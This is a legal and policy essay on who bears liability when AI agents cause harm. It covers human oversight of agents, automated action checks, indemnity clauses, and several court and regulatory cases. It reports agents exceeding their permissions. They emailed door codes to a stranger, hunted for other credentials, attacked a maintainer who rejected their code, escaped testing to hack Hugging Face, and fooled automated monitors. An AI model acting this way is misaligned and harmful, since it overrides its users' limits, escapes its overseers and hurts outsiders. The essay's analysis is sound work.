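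Approving a plan takes only one decision, and the plan describes the job in terms the user understands. People also seem to take plans more seriously than requests to take individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Some of that gap must come from users who wanted the job done differently. But a plan can't cover later events. If the owner had approved one on Friday, it would have said something like "answer routine messages" and wouldn't have covered the stranger's message on Sunday.

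Checking results afterwards works if the user can reverse them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin, so that the user can still stop or undo an action. The user also has to find out what happened, and the agent may not tell her. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which one page contained a fact that made the requested step harmful. In one set of runs, agents took the harmful step and told the user nothing 76.7% of the time, and took it and told the user 1.3% of the time.

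Rules set in advance can work while the user is asleep. Forty boxes of gloves cost $400, so a $500 spending limit would have stopped the order for 400 boxes. A rule against emailing new addresses without permission would have protected the door codes. But the owner would have had to think of both dangers on Friday, including that a stranger might pose as a supplier.

Overnight, the user can supervise the agent only through the rules she set, any plan she approved and a review of the results in the morning. She can approve individual actions only if the agent waits for her, and if it waits for approval of every action, it will get nothing done while she sleeps. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An agent with that requirement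 could not answer a user's email while she slept.

### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice. She added that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, nobody can check those decisions as they are made, and the person can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

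An owner whose agent has ordered supplies for a year may no longer know how many gloves the firm uses, so she might not notice that the order for 400 boxes is wrong, though she would have in the first month.

The evidence on attention goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

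People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Dangerous requests from a good agent should be much rarer than one in 100.

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency, which is monitoring a system too little because it usually works, from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what a system proposes without checking it enough. They found that complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. Almost every user of an agent is in that position, since people use agents to free themselves for something else. They also found automation bias among experts as well as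 beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. A term that tells users to check the agent's actions is an instruction of this kind.

Most of this research concerned cockpits, control rooms and laboratory tasks, where the operator watches a steady stream of signals. People supervising agents might do better, because an approval prompt interrupts them and requires a response.

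### What people do with approval prompts

So far, people don't seem able to supervise agents that run on their own. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company put the figure at 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because if one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8% of requests.

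Anthropic therefore ran an experiment using a permission prompt with a known right answer. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a steep example of the habituation that researchers have found with security warnings.

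An automatic check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it let through, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943, which is hardly better than the check alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and it benefits when customers run agents for longer. The testers also had no project at stake, and someone guarding a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. Even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

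Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People sometimes approve a command because they can't tell what it does. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report this among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and attribute it to fatigue, lack of expertise or both. Attackers could exploit either weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them a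 harmless-looking summary.

Reviewing finished work is difficult too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code, but participants still handed over the defective code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

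People who fixed the hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Participants fixed half of the defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people may become less vigilant after the agent completes even one task without trouble.

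Supervision does help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using manipulative web pages on their own with people overseeing Operator on similar pages. Oversight made people better at avoiding the tricks, but it narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Participants had no other task while they watched, and letting the agent's playback continue counted as approval. People who check on an agent only occasionally while doing other work will do worse.

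People rate their own supervision more favorably. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests. The survey and Anthropic's experiment involved different people, and someone can read a prompt closely and still misjudge it, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Even so, a court should be wary of a user's confident testimony that she always checked.

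### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic has also studied how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on the study, the share was over 40% among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for beginners.

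One reading is that experienced users supervise differently. They stop approving every action and intervene when something looks wrong, as a manager might with a trusted employee. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each item himself when the work affects other teams.

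The figures are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and Anthropic notes, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of them may just have changed a default they disliked. An interruption rate also doesn't show how many errors people missed. Users can't interrupt an agent while they are asleep, and the typical turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, so most of this supervision took place with the user nearby.

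People seem to pay less attention to an agent once it has worked well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues. In their experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely delegated. Knowledge of programming did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

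So the cleaning firm's owner can probably review glove orders fairly well but computer commands poorly, no matter how long she has used the agent. A provider that expects every user to review every kind of action ignores this difference.

### What 20 minutes of review buys

Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day and its user spends 20 seconds reviewing each, or 20 minutes a day in total. If one request in 500 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about every eight days. If she catches half of them, a dangerous action will get through about every 17 days.

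The table shows that the result depends heavily on the catch rate. Its last column is her review time divided by the number of dangerous requests she stops.

| Dangerous requests caught | One gets through about every | Review time for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days | 56 hours |
| 13.6% | 10 days | 20 hours |
| 50% | 17 days | 5.6 hours |
| 90% | 83 days | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 2.3 years | 2.8 hours |

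If she approved everything without looking, a dangerous action would get through about every eight days. At the 13.6% rate Anthropic measured, she would be only slightly safer than that.

The danger rate is an assumption, and a better agent would make dangerous requests less often. Suppose they became ten times rarer, and her catch rate fell from 50% to 13.6% because she had stopped expecting trouble. She would be much safer than before, since a dangerous action would get through only once every 96 days. But she would now spend about 200 hours reviewing requests for each dangerous one she stopped. These numbers illustrate Bainbridge's irony, because the checking the provider asks of her in its terms becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves.

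By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

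### Built-in checks and user-set rules

Providers have responded by moving much of the checking from the user to software. Anthropic made auto mode, its automatic check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

The check is a separate model that reviews each significant action before it happens. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The check blocks an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor, so it didn't have this check. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach, and after three blocks in a row, the agent must go back to the user.

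Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up" hasn't necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. The check could make the same mistake with the owner's instruction to answer routine messages, if it treated that as permission to send a supplier whatever he asked for.

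OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. In one sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where no approval was necessary. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and three of the refusals ended with a question to the user. In tests on invented cases of an agent overstepping, it refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes fooled it and that it offers no guarantees.

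OpenAI lets users set their own preferences for dots through Custom Rules, and it provides "a separate check before dots act" (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Some decisions still go to the user. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a television its user bought has dropped by $300, reads the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

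Together, these features make it much more realistic for a user to supervise the agent. With 200 times fewer prompts, the person in the worked example would see about two a week instead of 60 a day. She could spend five minutes on each and still save more than 90% of her time. Each prompt would also be more likely to matter, and Wolfe's searchers did best under that condition.

Writing rules for an agent suits people better than watching it, because they can write the rules when they are awake and thinking about risk. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, published two days after OpenAI opened dots to cheaper subscriptions, contrasts an agent that finds a better internet deal with one that signs the user up for it. Most people could state that boundary in a sentence. But a rule written in ordinary language protects the user only if the software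 interprets it as the user intended, so a spending limit that the payment system enforces is safer than a request not to spend too much.

Dangerous requests that the check wrongly approves are a harder problem, because no person ever sees them. If the check misses a tenth of the dangerous requests in the worked example, one gets through every 83 days. The provider's terms may still make the user responsible for it. Anthropic's terms also leave her to confirm the agent's actions, although the company explains in its own product post that people do this badly and that software should do most of it. Reviewing the results would come too late to stop the email with the door codes, though the company could answer that users can still review them, and it does recommend that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

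### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human, even if that person barely controlled it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. A user who reads an agent's report that a job is finished is in much the same position, since the report may describe what the agent tried to do rather than what it did.

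A responsibility clause goes further than the habit Elish described, because it assigns blame before anything has gone wrong. An approval prompt can then provide a record that the user allowed the action. But if 86% of professional testers approve an obviously dangerous command, one user's approval is weak evidence of carelessness.

The comparison has limits, because the plant's operators didn't choose its control panel, whereas an agent's owner chose to use it, saves time with it and can switch it off. Some users are also careless, and a provider shouldn't have to pay when someone reads a clear warning about a deletion and approves it anyway. Elish's idea explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

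It does direct attention to what each person could control, and when. On Friday, the owner could decide which accounts to connect, how much the agent could spend and whom it could email, so it is fair to hold her to those choices if the product made them clear. By Sunday, the agent was answering a stranger while she was away, and only the provider's software could have stopped the email.

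## Harm to people who never accepted the terms

The provider's disclaimer doesn't bind the burgled client, who never agreed to it. But US courts once made it hard for people to sue a manufacturer unless they had bought from it directly and so had a contract with it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of his car over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Since then, people hurt by a manufacturer's carelessness have generally been able to sue without a contract.

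The client still has to prove a claim, and the type of loss matters. The rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss shouldn't stop the client, because stolen goods are lost property. The rule probably would stop the people who arrived to collect hire cars on the weekend when PocketOS had no record of their bookings. They lost time and perhaps the cost of hiring another car, and their best claim is against the rental firm that promised them a car.

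### How an indemnity passes the cost back

If the client wins $9,000 from the provider for the burglary and the provider invokes the indemnity, the owner could easily owe more for the provider's legal fees than for the damages. If the defence cost $40,000, she could owe $49,000 in total. Under a clause as broad as Anthropic's, she could owe the $40,000 even if the provider won.

Courts are wary of clauses that make one party pay for another's carelessness. In Texas, an indemnity covers the provider's own negligence only if that coverage is express and conspicuous. California courts usually require clear wording before they apply an indemnity to a company's own active negligence. A clause that mentions only the user's "use of" the service may therefore fail if the client has proved that the provider was careless. Consumers could also argue that the clause is unconscionable or, in the EU and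 UK, unfair.

Even a valid indemnity protects the provider only up to what the user can pay. Suppose the burglar found the client at home and caused injuries that led to $600,000 in damages, and the owner has $25,000. A provider that paid the client in full would recover about 4% of that from the owner, and bankruptcy could wipe out most of what she still owed.

Her insurance might not help either, since many business policies exclude liability a firm took on by contract. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell cover for AI, including a product for small businesses launched in March 2026. Where the liable party can't pay, Yao thinks compulsory insurance, strict liability or a compensation fund would serve victims better than carefully dividing blame.

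### When the user is at fault

The client could also sue the owner for negligence. The best evidence would be the permissions the owner chose on Friday, which gave the agent access to door codes it didn't need for ordering gloves or answering routine messages.

Her instructions matter too. "Answer routine messages" is vague, but telling the agent to give suppliers whatever they asked for, or ignoring signs of trouble, would be much worse. If the agent had sent one client's invoice to another the week before and she had left it running unchanged, a jury could find that she knew it was unsafe with private information. The law already works in much the same way for people who lend a car to a driver they know is dangerous.

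She would reply that a burglar committed the crime, and courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's crime. But burglary is the obvious risk of giving a stranger a door code. The cleaning contract may also promise to keep the codes confidential, and then the client might not have to prove carelessness.

If an employee had carelessly emailed the codes, the firm would have been liable even if the owner had trained him well. Because software isn't an employee, the client may have to show that the owner herself was careless. The client would then be worse off because the owner had replaced a person with a program. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because businesses would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software that excuses them from paying for mistakes.

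### Air Canada and Workday

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it described as treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

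Schneier sees the Air Canada decision as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. The precedent is modest because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada mentioned its contract terms but didn't produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

An outsider can sometimes sue the software's vendor directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

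In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley's main claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday* depends on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it wouldn't automatically apply to the burgled client. But no agreement about risk between Workday and the employers could take away Mobley's statutory claim.

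### Google's AI summaries in the German courts

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected the argument that users can check an AI's work. Two related publishing companies had complained about the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for a scam. The summary for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps and unjustified bills. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

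LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and came from an AI that only Google could control. The court also worried about a gap in protection, since the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made.

Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline that misleads people who read only the front page. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Similarly, an agent sold to work unattended is much less useful if its provider asks users to review every step.

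The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. It was an interim injunction that awarded no damages and set fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers had reported the summary before going to court, and a similar one still appeared eight days later. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal.

A Berlin court ruled the other way within days, in a case about a perfume company's complaint over AI-generated content on imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. Grünecker, a law firm, finds this closer to how such systems work and warns that the Munich approach could make providers too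 restrictive. The two rulings are partly compatible, since the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, while the Munich summary contained accusations that no linked website had made. The Berlin reasoning also gives little help to the provider of an agent that emails door codes, because the email does not come from another website.

The Munich court noted that the summary carried no warning about its reliability, so it didn't decide whether one would have helped Google. In defamation, a warning to users can weaken an outsider's claim, because the claim depends on how a reader would understand the words. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings and other signs of error in the conversation meant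 a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. This reasoning doesn't extend to most actions. If an agent leaks a door code, for example, a burglar can use it even if the agent's users were warned that it makes mistakes.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him personally. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and blog with minimal prompts, and hadn't reviewed the post before it appeared.

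The operator had the most control and could have withheld permission to blog, asked to see drafts or taken the post down. A program that answers criticism and publishes without review will foreseeably say something harmful about someone, even if the operator never imagined an attack on a named person and nobody could predict the words.

The agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw, free software that wakes agents on a schedule and lets them act across several services. Its developers chose the default settings and could have required approval before agents published anything about a named person. But the developers can't monitor or stop each agent once someone has installed such software on their own machine. Yao points out that a single permission prompt during setup does little once an agent has been acting for weeks.

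A model provider can train its model to refuse to write personal attacks and monitor its servers for abuse. But the provider may see only a request for a critical blog post, which is usually lawful, and it can't control where the text goes. Yao expects the evidence in such a case to include records of switching between models, so even establishing which company's model wrote the post might be hard.

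If Shambaugh sued in the US, he would first have to show that the post contained false statements of fact, because harsh opinions aren't defamatory. As a private person, he would also have to prove at least negligence, and letting a program publish posts about people without reading them first looks negligent. If a court considered him a public figure, he would have to show that the operator knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which would be harder if the operator had never read the post than if they had read and approved it.

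### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao proposes allocating responsibility in such cases by classifying the harmful step rather than the whole incident. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and the ordinary law on defects and warnings applies. In joint planning, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent recommends something and a person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that no person gave it.

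A court would classify the step from the agent's log by asking four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk line, for example by affecting an outsider or being irreversible, without confirmation?

If the agent used an unauthorised means to reach the user's goal, the case is joint planning, and the user shares the blame, mainly for knowingly giving the agent too much freedom. If the agent replaced the user's goal, the case is drift. Yao borrows the rule for drift from employment law, under which an employer isn't responsible for the acts of an employee who abandons the job for a "frolic" of his own. The user would no longer be responsible for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

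Responsibility for the door codes is fairly easy to assign. Replying to a supplier is an ordinary way to answer messages, so this is joint planning, and the agent took a high-risk action without asking. This suggests that the provider is mainly responsible, but the owner shares some responsibility because she gave the agent the codes.

The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Yao divides it into stages: joint planning when the operator set the agent up, a shift towards drift when the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, and then a question of design when nobody had to approve the post. But the whole episode could also count as joint planning under the four questions. The operator wanted the agent to get code accepted, answer comments and blog, and a post pressuring the person who rejected the code serves that goal, though in an ugly way.

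The category matters because classifying the conduct as drift would release the operator from responsibility for it. That could also reward people who supervise least, since their agents have the most room to drift. Yao avoids this result by still asking how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. Those are ordinary negligence questions, so the framework is more useful for finding the step that went wrong than for deciding who should pay.

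The comparison with employment could also leave a victim with no one to sue. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian while on a personal errand, the employer is generally not liable, but the pedestrian can still sue the driver. An AI agent can't be sued. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable instead, but in US law that liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage caused by commercial products. It may not cover Shambaugh's case, because the harm was to his reputation and OpenClaw is free.

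Logs are another difficulty because the person with the most to lose may control them. If records are missing or selective, Yao would let courts assume that the omitted material would hurt that person's case. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against actual court decisions.

### What a jury's percentages mean

Suppose a jury values the client's loss at $9,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the burglar, 30% to the owner and 20% to the provider. If the police never find the burglar, the client can collect the full $9,000 only if the state applies joint liability, which lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one defendant.

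In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as stolen goods, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and distress. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than half the responsibility, so this provider would pay only its own 20%. The table's figures for joint liability are based on the assumption that the owner and the provider split the burglar's share in proportion to their own shares.

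| Rule and circumstances | Client receives | Owner bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, no indemnity | $4,500 | $2,700 | $1,800 |
| Separate shares, valid indemnity | $4,500 | $4,500 | $0 |
| Separate shares, owner has no money | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Joint liability, no indemnity | $9,000 | $5,400 | $3,600 |
| Joint liability, valid indemnity | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability, owner has no money | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

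The indemnity moves the provider's share of the loss to the owner, not counting legal fees. This changes nothing for the client as long as the owner can pay. Joint liability matters much more to the client because it determines who bears the loss when someone at fault can't pay or can't be found. If the owner has no money, joint liability makes a provider that was only 20% at fault pay for everything, which explains why companies dislike the rule. Without joint liability, the client loses $7,200 despite having done nothing wrong.

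### When a provider's own agents cause the harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer was using them, so OpenAI had no user to hold responsible.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the allegations, many of which LASST took from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to block high-risk hacking. The agents used a flaw in an internal tool to reach the internet by 26 May, and took control of that tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in all. If these dates are right, OpenAI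 had weeks to notice the danger.

LASST relies on a California statute against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. California law also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. But LASST still has to prove knowledge, and the agents' knowledge may not count as the company's. LASST answers that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

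LASST sued because Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had not, LASST's founder told WIRED. LASST must show a loss of its own under California's unfair competition law, so it cites dozens of staff hours spent briefing officials and the public about the attack. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face, because LASST asks for an injunction and the unfair competition law doesn't let private claimants recover damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

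*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California brought its own suit on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and objects that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. Evidence of those losses of control would greatly help a victim who sued for negligence, though the order of events would matter.

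Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups make similar claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

All of these suits depend on showing that the companies did something wrong. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. If a provider took every sensible precaution and its agents still escaped, a victim would recover nothing in negligence. Strict liability would make the provider pay, on the view that whoever chooses to take the risk should cover its costs. The usual objection is that this would discourage useful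 testing, including tests designed to make agents safer.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies often disclose risks they think are unlikely, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects to pay damages.

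## What regulators and legislators have said

A user's agreement with a provider doesn't bind the government. An agency can therefore act against the provider even when the provider's terms would defeat the user's own claim, although it can't always get the user's money back. Official statements about agents also vary greatly in legal force. Courts must apply a statute, and an enforcement order binds the company it names. Guidance only indicates how an agency is likely to read the law, and remarks at a conference aren't binding.

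### The FTC on fine print

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban legally binds providers and deploying companies, but not people who use agents at home. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The statement is guidance, but federal appeals courts use nearly the same test.

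The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. It wrote that accurate details may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. It also wrote that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices". A company that first attracted a customer by deceiving her may have broken the law even if she then learned the facts.

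Suppose a provider advertises an agent that runs a small firm's office while the owner is away, but its terms require her to review everything the agent sends. The provider can argue that the advertisement is literally true because the agent does keep working. But the FTC also considers implied claims, and if reasonable consumers could understand an advertisement in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. The owner might reasonably have thought she could safely leave the agent alone. The FTC might need a survey to show that other customers thought so too.

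A good disclaimer can still work. In its guidance on online advertising, the FTC (2013) advised companies to build limits into the claim itself when practical, and to make any separate disclosure clear and conspicuous. For example, a provider could advertise its agent as drafting replies overnight for the user to approve in the morning. In later advice on fine print, the FTC wrote that if a disclosure is clear, "consumers don't have to hunt for it". A duty to review the agent's work that appears only in the terms of service would fail that test, since only one or two shoppers in 1,000 open them.

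The FTC also said in 1983 that it would think carefully before bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat business. This exception fits agents poorly. A $20 monthly subscription is cheap and renews often, but a subscriber can't easily find out how often an agent misreads a quantity or acts on what a stranger tells it.

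The FTC has used Section 5 against companies that oversold AI. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI over its marketing of software that was supposed to replace phone sales staff. A provider that exaggerated how safely its agent could work alone could face the same kind of case.

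Section 5 is less useful for recovering a loss. Private parties can't sue under it, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision the FTC has had to use slower procedures to obtain refunds. The cleaning firm's owner would need to sue under a state consumer protection law that covers small businesses, and the terms she accepted might require her to arbitrate that claim.

### Ferguson's remarks and the Rytr dissent

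At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised people who describe agents in human terms to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

News outlets differed on whom Ferguson's remarks were aimed at, but in each account responsibility falls on whoever gave the instruction. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents the remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents. Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) presents them as a warning to AI companies and places accountability on human operators. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*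 reports that Ferguson suggested developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security tests that result in hacks.

That principle could also be used against an ordinary user. A provider could quote Ferguson to the cleaning firm's owner, who told the agent to order gloves. She would reply that she asked for 40 boxes and the agent ordered 400. Providers write disclaimers mainly for cases like hers, where the tool departs from its instructions, but Ferguson's example concerns a tool that follows them.

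Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but they are consistent with a position he took two years earlier. Rytr sold a package of over 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving businesses the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled without admitting liability and accepted broad restrictions on its services (Parker Poe, 2025).

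Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had not identified any false review published using the tool. He pointed out that people can also use pencils and word processors to deceive. In his view, a toolmaker breaks Section 5 if its product has no real lawful use, or if the toolmaker "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to break that law. On the same day, he voted for the case against DoNotPay, which concerned the company's claims about its own product.

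In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Fox Rothschild (2026) quotes a passage from the new order that repeats the dissent almost word for word, so the agency had adopted the minority's view. The FTC added that it would still pursue anyone who uses AI to break the law or deceives consumers about what their AI can do, according to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*.

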